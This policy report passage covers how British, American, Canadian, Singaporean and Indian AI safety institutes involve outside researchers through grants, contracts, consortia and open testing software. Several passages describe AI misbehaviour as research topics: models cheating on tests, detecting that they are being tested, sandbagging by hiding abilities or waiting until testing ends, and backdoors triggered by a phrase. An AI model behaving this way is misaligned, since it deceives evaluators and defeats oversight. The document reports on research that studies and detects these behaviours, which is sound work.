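The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the initials CAISI with the American body, joined the Alignment Project at its launch. It paid for Canadian researchers through the research programme it runs with CIFAR, a Canadian research charity. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that the programme had funded four Canadians, two at Amii and two at Toronto's Vector Institute.

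The two Amii researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, each received specialised computing and $165,000 for a year, with the option of a second. If these are Canadian dollars, each award is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the scheme's average. Kong is testing whether continued training can correct a model that has learned to cheat. Jiang is using statistical methods for rare events to estimate failures that ordinary tests miss.

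Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of its industry department, joined the scheme in February 2026. The UK government named it as a funder without giving an amount, so its share could be anywhere from a token sum to a few million pounds. Joining a scheme like this lets a small institute fund research without finding applicants or checking proposals itself, because AISI has already done both.

### What the contract says

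DSIT has published the standard agreement for projects it funds itself. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), this agreement is typically not negotiable. Other funders can use their own terms, so a Canadian grantee or one paid by a charity may have signed something different.

The grant's ownership terms are more favourable to researchers than those in UKRI's secondment contract, under which work done for a department belongs to the Crown. Under the grant, the grantee owns everything the project produces. DSIT gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it in support of other projects, and can publish it, sell it or let others use it. A university could still license a testing tool to a company, but it couldn't promise that company exclusive use.

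The rules on publication are less clear. The agreement doesn't require the grantee to submit papers for approval, and it allows a research grant to be spent on publishing the results. Its definition of confidential information is broad enough to include anything the parties develop during the project. But the grantee must keep only the department's information secret, and the results belong to the grantee, so an ordinary paper should be protected. However, the AI Security Institute told applicants that the funders would decide on any publication limits case by case, and advised them to check before releasing results.

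DSIT also has considerable power over the project once it begins. It reviews the grant every month and can change the work or the amount with reasonable notice, while the grantee can't change the work on its own. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also stop the money, or demand it back, if an employee of the grantee "brings the Authority into disrepute", which the agreement doesn't define. A university whose professor publicly attacked AISI's testing would have good grounds to argue that fair criticism doesn't count, but its finance office might still ask the professor to wait until the project was over. An official left a margin comment beside this part of the published agreement, asking a colleague whether it needs changing, so the signed versions may be different.

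Grantees claim their costs back each month, after they have spent the money. A grantee spending £450,000 over a year would have to cover an average of £37,500 a month before claiming it back. A large university can do that easily, but a small nonprofit may need the single advance payment that DSIT allows in exceptional cases.

The checks on applicants are mostly financial. AISI confirms that the organisation is legally registered, looks for signs of fraud and assesses whether it is financially sound. It doesn't restrict applicants by nationality, and neither the guidance nor the standard agreement requires security vetting. The Brazilian researcher in London, who would struggle to get a vetted post at AISI, could lead one of these projects as long as her university employed her throughout. An independent researcher could also apply, and AISI might find an organisation to hold the grant money.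 A doctoral student without an employment contract could join a team but not lead it.

### What grantees can use

Grantees don't seem to get access to unreleased models. DSIT's standard agreement has no clause on model access. The scheme's website lists cloud computing, advice from AISI's alignment team and credits for using commercial models through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model. Applicants could also ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security. AISI's own staff have what the institute calls "priority access to top models". Grantees might still arrange access to unreleased models privately with a developer.

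Confidentiality limits some projects less than others. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their work with mathematics. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has DSIT funding for five full-time researchers over two years to study "test awareness", a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests could undermine AISI's test results. The team plans to release its methods and code, including ways to look for test awareness inside a model and to reduce it.

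API credits wouldn't be enough for that project, because an API normally shows a researcher what a model writes but not the calculations behind it. The team can instead use models whose weights anyone can download. At least in hacking ability, these are not far behind the best closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An outside team can learn a good deal about how open models work, but if it finds a fault in one, it can't check whether a developer's newest closed model has the same fault.

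The research sponsor could fill part of this gap. An AISI researcher who has seen an unreleased model recognise that it is being tested could steer a grantee towards the right experiment without explaining why, but the grantee would then be relying on advice they can't check.

### Do company donors bend the agenda?

The Alignment Project takes money from companies that stand to gain from its results. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, are donors. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which have large investments in AI companies, also contribute. These donors might favour research that helps them sell models and might avoid projects that would embarrass them.

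OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one, and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the scheme can fund. The timing supports this. AISI published its research priorities in July 2025 and closed applications that September, and OpenAI's support became public in February 2026. By then experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals for AISI, so OpenAI could hardly have shaped what people proposed.

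OpenAI's promise covers only OpenAI, and the Alignment Project's rules give funders more freedom than that. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, an independent panel assesses the full applications, and then each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". The final decisions take these reviews into account. A company couldn't force a bad proposal through, because every project has to meet AISI's five tests, which include relevance and feasibility, but it could choose the good proposals it liked best. Canada's institute made a similar choice when it funded Canadians. That is reasonable for a government, but it would look worse if a company passed over critics of its products.

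Anthropic and Amazon also joined before OpenAI, and were already members when AISI launched the scheme. They might have influenced its priorities, though there is no sign that they did. The priorities cover two broad questions, how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. An academic who distrusts the companies could work on either question. A project investigating whether a company had broken its own safety promises would have been harder to fit within the priorities, whether or not companies helped fund the scheme. Applicants also had to consider how their research would meet "industry or regulatory needs", which favours work that developers can use.

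A separate concern is that some of the scheme's advisers have ties to an AI company or a grant recipient. Zico Kolter, who ran one of AISI's early joint projects, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Yoshua Bengio is also on the advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won a grant to develop an AI system designed to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own. These ties don't mean that either man did anything wrong. AISI said that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and separate reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. In a field this small, a board without any such ties would probably lack expertise. AISI could still reassure people by publishing who withdrew from which decisions, who funded each project, and any scores the funder gave.

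There is little evidence that donors have influenced the choice of projects so far, but the rules would allow it. Dependence on donors may be a bigger danger than interference by them. If a scheme needs new donations for its next round, the people who run it have a reason to avoid upsetting potential donors, even if those donors never ask for anything.

The government has since accepted company help on a much larger scale. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says that government funding and company commitments could together reach £300 million. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that £100 million of that is public money, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits and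 model access, but no cash.

The companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the headline value, compared with OpenAI's fifth of the Alignment Project. Credits probably cost a company less than their stated value, and researchers can spend them only on that company's models. The lab's scientists could get better access to models than AISI's grantees have. But if they build their methods around the two companies' products, switching will be expensive when the credits run out, and it will be awkward to report that the products don't work well.

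## Consortia, university-based institutes and open software

Besides grants, which pay one team for a fixed period, governments have set up longer-lasting arrangements in which many outside organisations work with an institute on common problems. The largest is an American consortium with hundreds of members. Canada, Singapore and India have placed some or all of their institutes' research in universities and similar bodies. AISI also gives away the software it uses to run tests, so anyone who can program can write a test with it.

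### Joining the American consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and it began work in January 2024. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) reports that more than 600 organisations expressed interest and NIST chose about 200. The consortium later grew to more than 280 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, broadened its goals and invited new members.

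An organisation applies with a letter describing the role it wants, its expertise and any products or data it would bring. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. The letter shouldn't contain trade secrets, because NIST won't treat anything in it as confidential. NIST screens the applicants and selects from the complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. It asks each new member to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside parties.

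Foreign organisations can apply to join NIST's AI Consortium, but individuals can't. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members must be legal entities, and the contract must name every person who takes part, even someone who helps informally and never deals with NIST. A professor who wants a new doctoral student to help for a month must therefore wait for NIST to return a signed amendment naming the student.

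Members contribute expertise in subjects ranging from data documentation to psychometrics, the science of designing and scoring tests. They can also offer models, data, computing infrastructure or rooms for workshops. They aren't paid, because federal law lets a laboratory contribute staff and equipment to a CRADA but not pay its partner. Formally equal membership therefore probably favours large AI companies, which can easily spare several engineers for a working group, while a civil rights organisation with ten employees would have to take someone off other work.

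### What the contract protects

Congress designed CRADAs to help companies turn government research into products, and the secrecy rules reflect this. If a company brings a trade secret into the project, the law forbids the government to disclose it, with no time limit. The laboratory may also withhold results the project produces for up to five years, but only if they would have been trade secrets or confidential business information had they come from the company. During that time, journalists and rival companies can't get them through the Freedom of Information Act.

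The law ordinarily allows up to five years, but NIST has described a much shorter normal period. It allows up to one year if its lead researcher considers that appropriate, and up to five in "extraordinary cases" if the laboratory's director approves. Even one year is a long time in this field. After five years, most AI test results would be of only historical interest, since a result from December 2021 would predate ChatGPT.

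A 2021 law lets federal agencies keep some results secret for longer, up to 30 years, if bringing them to market could reasonably take that long. The US Department of Energy's 2022 *Interim General Guidance Regarding Up to Thirty-Year Protected CRADA Information* applies this to the department's own laboratories. A partner has to justify the period it wants for each category of information, which can include source code. Officials should consider the harm from restricting publication, but they shouldn't unreasonably refuse a request that has a good commercial justification. This could matter for AI testing because CAISI works with the department on national security risks. However, the 30-year rule is a poor fit for dangerous findings, such as methods for defeating a model's safeguards, because it is meant to give companies time to sell a product, whereas these findings are withheld to prevent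 misuse.

Under the usual terms, as NIST (2009) summarises them, each party may own what its employees invent. The partner also gets the first option to license, on reasonable commercial terms, inventions that NIST's researchers make alone or with the partner's researchers. Products based on these inventions must be substantially manufactured in the United States. The consortium has its own version of the contract, which NIST gives to qualifying applicants. An arrangement among hundreds of members may need different licensing terms.

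Suppose a company brings the design of an unreleased content filter to a project, and a university and NIST measure how often it fails. The design stays confidential for as long as it is a trade secret. The failure rate might count as confidential business information, and NIST could then withhold it for a year. If the university's team invented a better way to measure failures, the university could own the method.

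The consortium's contract also limits what members say in public. Since the 2026 amendment, they may describe the consortium only in a set three-sentence statement, although they can share NIST's own announcements. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against a member who goes further. Anyone planning an outside article, such as an op-ed, should send the draft to NIST's membership staff and press office for review and clearance. The limit applies to statements about the consortium and shouldn't affect a university's unrelated research. But a nonprofit that thinks the consortium is too close to industry would have to ask NIST's press office before saying so. AISI's standard grant agreement gives the department a lot of power but doesn't require this kind of approval.

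### What the consortium has produced

The consortium began with five working groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, tests of what models can do, attacks on models to find weaknesses, and safety and security. In 2024 NIST published guidance on some of the same subjects, including a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It is hard to tell how much the consortium's members contributed, because NIST also took comments from the public.

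There are now six task groups, some of which are developing specific products. One is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which NIST will pass to the private bodies that write the final standards. Another is preparing templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. A third is working on ways to label the risks found in NIST's AI assessments. NIST is also restarting a lapsed group on chemical and biological security. Another group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on faults in language models such as leaked information and bad reasoning.

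None of this gives members access to unreleased models. The standard statement members must use says that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". A company could still bring a model to a project, but CAISI does its pre-release testing outside the consortium, under separate agreements. National security research would also be separate. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, reports that NIST alone would decide which members could join that research, and that those members would face extra security requirements.

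The consortium is open in late 2026, but there is little public evidence of what it is doing. In May NIST (2026) described the consortium's research as "ongoing". Two months later NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had at least slowed. NIST updated the application page on 20 October and was still inviting new members. On that page NIST now uses "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence". This change of wording may have been the reason for the update, so the update doesn't prove that any task group had met. NIST promises a complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members only.

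The consortium's connection to CAISI has also become less clear. It was founded in the institute's name, but NIST now presents it as NIST's own and doesn't list running it among CAISI's duties. CAISI can still sign CRADAs with single partners. It has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for computing on data held by different organisations without pooling it. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the two will do research together. Such an agreement gives an outside group a direct working relationship with the institute, which is hard to get as one of the consortium's 280 members.

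### Research in universities: Canada, Singapore and India

Another way to involve academics is to put the institute's research where they already work, as Canada has done with part of its programme. Its AI Safety Institute uses CIFAR, the research charity that also handled Canada's share of the Alignment Project, to fund projects chosen from researchers' proposals. Government-directed research goes through the National Research Council, a federal agency with its own scientists.

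The CIFAR programme had 16 projects by February 2026, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Two academics, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct it. The researchers keep their jobs at universities and at institutes such as Vector in Toronto, so they don't face the civil service's hiring rules. The programme has also set up research networks on fake evidence in court cases and on the unequal treatment of different languages, subjects that a testing laboratory might neglect.

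CIFAR offers its alignment researchers money, specialised computing and expert support, but doesn't list access to unreleased models among the benefits. Some of these researchers have little need for it. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, is generating artificial data from simulated particle physics. Because he knows the rules that produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned them, which is much harder with text from the internet. Zhijing Jin, also in Toronto, is using game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave. Lack of access would be a much bigger problem for a researcher who wanted to know whether a company's next model was safe to release.

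Singapore went further by making a university centre its national AI safety institute in 2024. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University had opened in 2022 with 50 million Singapore dollars (about US$37 million) in start-up funding. Its executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a professor at the university. CFG wrote in 2024 that the centre works on testing, safer model design and ways to tell where a piece of content came from. The government stays involved through the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the sector and runs AI testing projects.

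When Singapore reports that it has tested a model, the government authority may have done so without the researchers at the university's centre. CFG credited Singapore with having already "red-teamed" a frontier model (attacked it to find its weaknesses), but didn't say whether this was before the model's release. In the international network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, British, American and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could already download that model, so the partners could compare their methods without negotiating with a company over secrets.

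India's institute, announced in January 2025, is the most spread out of the three. The government calls its design "hub and spoke": a small central team coordinates, while universities and other partner institutions do the research with their own staff. The government had already chosen several of the early projects under its national AI programme. The Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur took on machine unlearning, and CivicDataLab, a nonprofit, worked on tools for auditing algorithms. Civil society groups can therefore lead research in this system, whereas none led a project under AISI's 20 systemic safety grants.

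Researchers in all three countries can usually stay on a university's payroll, which avoids most of the trouble with secondments. But university employment doesn't entitle them to see a company's model, and it may make the company more reluctant to share one. University laboratories have visiting students, foreign collaborators and professors who consult for other firms, and their staff expect to publish. An AISI employee who joins the list for one test can use the model on a secure government computer. An institute spread across several universities would have to provide the same security at each one or bring researchers to a central site, and the second option would be close to a secondment.

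Universities are better placed to work on languages, local laws and the effects of AI on particular groups, since much of this research can use released models. A team in India can test how a public chatbot handles medical questions in Tamil without asking permission. But it will get its results after the product is on sale, when the company has less reason to delay or change it.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

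Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) connects universities directly with the security services. The government launched it at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024 with about £8.2 million in funding. Its named partners included GCHQ, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and AISI. LASR studies threats both to and from AI systems. It focuses mainly on security, so it covers a narrower range of subjects than AISI did under its original name.

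Each of LASR's outside partners has a different job. LASR says Oxford contributes researchers from five departments and its cyber security capacity centre, who work on subjects such as supply chain weaknesses. Queen's University Belfast brings together companies and academics to develop and demonstrate AI security technology. The Alan Turing Institute does research for the laboratory's national security objectives and runs programmes with academics in Britain and "close allied nations". Plexal, an innovation company in London, recruits businesses and helps them turn research into products.

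Much of this work can be done in the open. LASR studies, among other subjects, the risk from pre-trained models, which companies often download and build into their own products. Somebody could tamper with such a model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. A doctoral student can plant a hidden trigger like this in a public model and test ways to find it. GCHQ may know whether a hostile state has tried the same thing, and although that knowledge would be classified, the agency could suggest the general problem to the student without explaining why it was urgent.

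LASR says that "agreed safeguards" shape each partnership, but it hasn't published the standard terms, so prospective researchers can't easily tell how freely they could publish. A paper could be delayed because the agencies object that it would help an attacker, or because a company wants time to sell the result, since commercialising research is one of LASR's main aims. The Heilbronn Institute's mathematicians can at least publish the half of their work that is their own in the normal way.

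Citizens of countries that aren't close allies may also find it harder to join if partners require vetting, as the Turing Institute did for its software post. Not all of LASR's university work has to require vetting, and a project on public models would have little reason to.

### Writing a test with Inspect

All these arrangements need a contract or at least an application. Someone who only wants to contribute a test can start with Inspect, the free software that AISI released in May 2024 for building and running AI tests. Anyone may use or change the code, including AI companies. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, replaced its own software with Inspect.

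A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver controls how the model tackles them, for example which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. The scorer marks the result by applying a fixed rule or by having another language model compare the answer with a marking guide. If the model has to run commands, Inspect can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes should do no damage.

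Whoever runs an Inspect test names the model at the start, so the same test file works with any model that Inspect can connect to. An engineer who knows about water treatment could write 50 tasks in which a model has to find faults in a simulated plant's control system, and try them at home on a cheap public model. AISI could then download her file, change the model name and run the test on an unreleased model. AISI's computers would run the test and log every message, command and score. The engineer would not need to know that the model existed or deal with the company that made it.

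AISI would first have to read her code carefully. Her scorer might send each answer to a commercial model for marking, so running it unchanged on a secret OpenAI model could send that model's answers to Anthropic. AISI could switch to a marker on its own computers, but a different marker may give different scores, so the result might not be comparable with hers.

Outsiders can also add tests to Inspect Evals, a public collection that AISI set up with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. By late 2025 it held more than 100 tests from a wide range of contributors. Many of these tests are Inspect versions of ones that researchers had already published. Maintainers review the code and ask contributors to check their results against those in the original paper. The Brazilian researcher in London could add a test in her first week there, without being vetted or signing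 a contract with AISI.

The engineer would learn how public models do on her tasks and what the reviewers think of her code. She might not learn whether AISI had used the test, which model it had tried or what the model scored. If public models find 40% of the faults and a secret one finds 90%, that is an important result about a risk she understands better than most of AISI's staff. But she may first hear of it in a published report, if there is one, and the report may not give a separate figure for her test.

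She would also miss the chance to correct mistakes. The 90% might mean that the model is very good at finding faults, or that it found the file with the answers. Given the cheating in AISI's own cyber tests, the second explanation is a realistic possibility. AISI's staff might notice, but the person who wrote a test often knows best what a suspicious solution looks like, and the transcripts she would need are on AISI's computers.

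Publishing the test creates another problem, because developers can train their models on it. A researcher could keep the test useful for longer by putting the code and a few sample tasks online and sending the rest to AISI privately, but that would make it harder for other researchers to check the work.

Once the company releases the model, she can run the test herself, but only on the version with its safeguards on. If the model refuses half the tasks, she won't know whether it could have done them.

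## Who sets the research agenda

An engineer can write a test in Inspect on any question she likes, but AISI decides whether to run it on an unreleased model. Similarly, in most outside work with the institutes, ministers and officials choose the main subjects, institute staff turn them into research plans, and outsiders have more say over the detailed questions than over the subjects.

### How AISI chooses its subjects

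UK AISI published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. According to the agenda, its staff prioritise research on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced models make them much worse. They also look for solutions that a government research body is best placed to deliver. The agenda covers six subjects: cyber-attacks, dangerous uses of science, other crimes, AI systems acting on their own, effects on society, and AI's ability to influence people.

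AISI's preference for work that suits a government affects which outsiders it needs. A university needs no help from the state to study whether a chatbot gives women worse advice than it gives men, but only vetted staff can compare a model's abilities with intelligence about a terrorist group. As AISI concentrates more on work that depends on state secrets, it has less need for people who study discrimination.

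AISI consults different people on each subject. It works with the Home Office, the police and the national security agencies to understand how criminals might use AI. Its staff talk regularly with developers and the wider research community about AI systems acting on their own. AISI may add topics after consulting experts, "informed by government priorities", but it doesn't explain how it picks the experts.

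AISI also leaves its work on dangerous science out of the agenda, and says it can't publish all its methods and objectives. A biologist who thinks AISI has missed a risk therefore can't tell from the agenda whether its staff are already studying it.

In other areas AISI gives enough detail for outsiders to start work. One is "sandbagging", when a model hides what it can do or would do. A model might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, wait until a date when testing is likely to be over, or perform badly on purpose when it detects a test. A university team could train a public model to do any of these and see which detection methods work. The agenda is partly a way for AISI to influence outsiders. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said AISI wanted to "galvanise other research bodies", according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

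In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government expected AISI to consult a broad range of partners on its first research agenda, and suggested that a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines could help assess risks. When AISI published its agenda 18 months later, it described partnerships and talks with experts but no public consultation.

### Workshops and problem books

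Outsiders had a clearer effect on AISI's first problem book, which covered AI and security. Its questions came from workshops at a one-day event in Las Vegas in August 2024, near the hacker convention DEF CON 32. The organiser, AI Security Forum (2024), chose attendees from applicants and expected about 180. AI Security Forum's *Workshops* lists Yarin Gal, then a research director at AISI, as host of a session on the security of frontier models.

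Participants looked for the most pressing problems in four areas: weaknesses in the software that generative AI runs on, the dangers of building models into other applications, the malicious use of open models, and the malicious use of closed models. The AI Safety Institute then used the results in choosing its priorities for joint projects with academics. This is one of the few cases in which an institute has publicly linked its priorities to what outsiders told it.

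The participants were there because they worked on securing AI systems, and Anthropic's head of information security was a keynote speaker. They were well placed to identify software flaws but unlikely to ask how a chatbot treats benefit claimants. Because a problem book records areas of consensus, it may also omit a concern that only one participant raises.

UK AISI organised the research questions for the Alignment Project, its largest grant scheme, by academic discipline so that economists or mathematicians could go straight to their own field. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute explains that some fields get more detail because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. Applicants could also propose problems that weren't on the list, as long as they concerned alignment or control, and AISI pointed applicants to other lists by Google DeepMind,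 Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

### Public comments and a defence workshop

In the United States, NIST regularly publishes drafts for anyone to comment on, as it is doing now with CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift. Commenting requires no contract or clearance, which suits small nonprofits, but comments come late in the process. A commenter might persuade CAISI to recruit different volunteers for an uplift study, but CAISI has already decided that uplift is worth measuring.

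Members of the NIST AI Consortium can get involved earlier. One of its task groups is supposed to identify and rank gaps in the science of AI testing, with input from many types of organisation. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, outsiders can't check whether a civil rights group's suggestion was considered as seriously as a large company's.

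The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), prepared a separate set of research challenges with guidance from CAISI and the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research. The challenges draw on several sources, including a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from the Pentagon. One aim is to steer the wider AI community towards abilities that are "also vital for national security". Companies and the military therefore helped to choose the problems, though academics who take them up may have plenty of freedom over their methods.

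### The 2024 listening session

On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US institute met academics and civil society groups at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The sociologist Alondra Nelson moderated with Christine Custis. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 organisations. The list includes Stanford, Berkeley, the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the National Fair Housing Alliance and two African institutions, but no major AI developer.

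The participants accepted that security risks mattered but wanted the institute to also study harms from AI already in use. Their examples included biased language models and failures of AI systems that run water supplies. They asked for tests of both the model itself and how people use it, designed with help from anthropologists and linguists. A linguist might notice, for example, that a model's safeguards fail in a language its developer barely tested.

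Participants also wanted to know what happened after a test. If the institute published only a score, outsiders wouldn't learn how the model had reached it or whether the developer had fixed anything. They suggested standard forms for reporting AI harms and a shared database that independent researchers could analyse. Governments might also reward civil society groups for contributing, since a charity may not have staff to spare to fill in forms.

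Later work matches some of these requests. The participants wanted countries to use compatible tests, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. In June 2026, AISI published a five-language test of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. Both institutes have also tested open models, though the participants also wanted small companies that build on such models to join the discussions.

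None of this proves that the session caused the work. Governments had created the network to compare methods, and AISI had its own reasons to test in several languages. The Institute for Advanced Study published the requests but no response to them, so there is no official record of which requests the US institute accepted.

On harm reporting, NIST has published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI. This could help a laboratory that loses control of an experiment, but it doesn't provide a database where a housing charity could report that a letting agent's software had rejected disabled tenants. The participants had also asked for standard ways to record where images and videos come from, and the US government removed work on this from the consortium's agreement six months later.

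### What the institutes don't test

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which took part in the Princeton session, had already criticised AISI for relying on tests of models. It interviewed dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society. It concluded that such tests are useful but can't establish on their own whether a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

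The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a company can adjust a model after a government safety institute has tested it, and that even a small change can affect the model's behaviour or override a safety feature. The test results may then be a poor guide to the version that millions of people use.

Its more basic argument is that safety depends on how people use a system. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and at what dose, but a tester of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether it will be used in a search engine or a hospital. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about disability benefits correctly in a laboratory. That score wouldn't show whether advisers in a busy office would stop checking the model's answers, or whether the 5% it gets wrong would mostly affect claimants with unusual conditions.

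The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to run tests with each sector's regulators and to study AI tools that the government was trying out. It also wanted companies to disclose the energy and water their models use and the working conditions behind them. It still saw a place for laboratory tests, which are useful for checking before release whether a model can help with a cyber-attack, for example.

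UK AISI has accepted much of the argument about use. In *Navigating the uncharted*, its societal resilience team agrees that the greatest risks from new technologies rarely come from the technology itself, and more often from how people adopt it. The team chose four priorities: relying on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. It offered grants for work on them through the Challenge Fund, and said it was also interested in monitoring AI in healthcare, education and justice.

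In AISI's founding paper, the government said the institute would never label a system "safe", regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model. The government was honest about the limits of testing, but a hospital would still need to know whether to buy a product. Regulators could answer that question if they had AISI's technical skills and could see its test results.

AISI has since done a good deal of research on AI in use, studying how chatbots inform voters, what makes AI persuasive, and how people use AI agents. The research on agents drew on 177,000 of the tools they work with. These studies show broad patterns, but they can't replace a test of one product in one benefits office. AISI's list of publications up to October 2026 includes nothing devoted to discrimination, which the government had by then told it not to work on.

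### From safety to security in Britain

The founding paper named biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects of AISI's early tests. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

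Both statements could be roughly true if AISI had never done much on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The tests it published in May 2024 support this, since they covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, AI agents and safeguards. The government was mostly dropping a promise that AISI had not yet kept, but the change mattered to researchers who had hoped to work with AISI on discrimination.

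Ten days after the announcement, Kyle defended the decision to the chair of the Commons science committee. He argued that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected an institute like AISI to deal with such risks. He said other parts of his department would continue to work on bias through AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. This gives a small institute a clearer task. But Kyle didn't say that anyone would check unreleased models for bias, and AISI was the part of the department with access to them.

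Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports his warning that ignoring bias could turn the public against AI, as scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain had shown. AI Now, an American research institute, objected to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argued that using frontier models in defence was itself a security risk because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

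Others thought AISI was still too focused on risk. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. Hospitals might well value such advice, but an institute whose job was to promote AI would find it harder to publish negative findings about it.

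### Removing safety and fairness from the American agreement

The US government changed what it wanted from outside researchers in March 2025. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, describes a new version of the agreement for members of the institute's consortium. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content, and wanted one working group to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

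President Trump ordered in January that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which he presented as necessary for American leadership. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he complained of censorship and regulation, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In July, Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with what he considered partisan bias, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In its AI plan, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* argues that this itself looks like censorship from above.

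Political bias in AI is a real problem that an institute could reasonably test for, and WIRED cited research showing that it can affect both liberals and conservatives. But Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, wrote that the earlier agreement had encouraged members to look for discrimination in model outputs, and called the change short-sighted. A researcher might, for example, send a model identical job applications under different names to see whether it prefers white applicants. This was plainly fairness research under the old wording, but a cautious university might worry that officials would call it ideological under the new one.

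The practical effect of the new wording is hard to measure. WIRED's reporter was unsure whether it would change what most researchers did. Stella Biderman, head of the nonprofit EleutherAI, thought the changes came almost directly from the White House and that the institute had probably needed to rewrite its plan to survive. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presented the renamed American institute as continuing its core mission.

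Research on some of the old subjects also continues where the government needs it. The consortium group that works with IARPA has "bias effects" in its name and, according to NIST, studies misinformation and other faults in language models. It aims to help intelligence analysts use these models with confidence. Similar work could benefit job applicants and tenants, but no agency is requesting it on their behalf.

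### How much say outsiders have

Institutes often describe very different relationships as "engagement" or "collaboration". The table separates them by what an outsider can actually do.

| Role | What the outsider can do | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Give an opinion that officials may ignore | The Princeton session, NIST's public comments, AISI's workshops |
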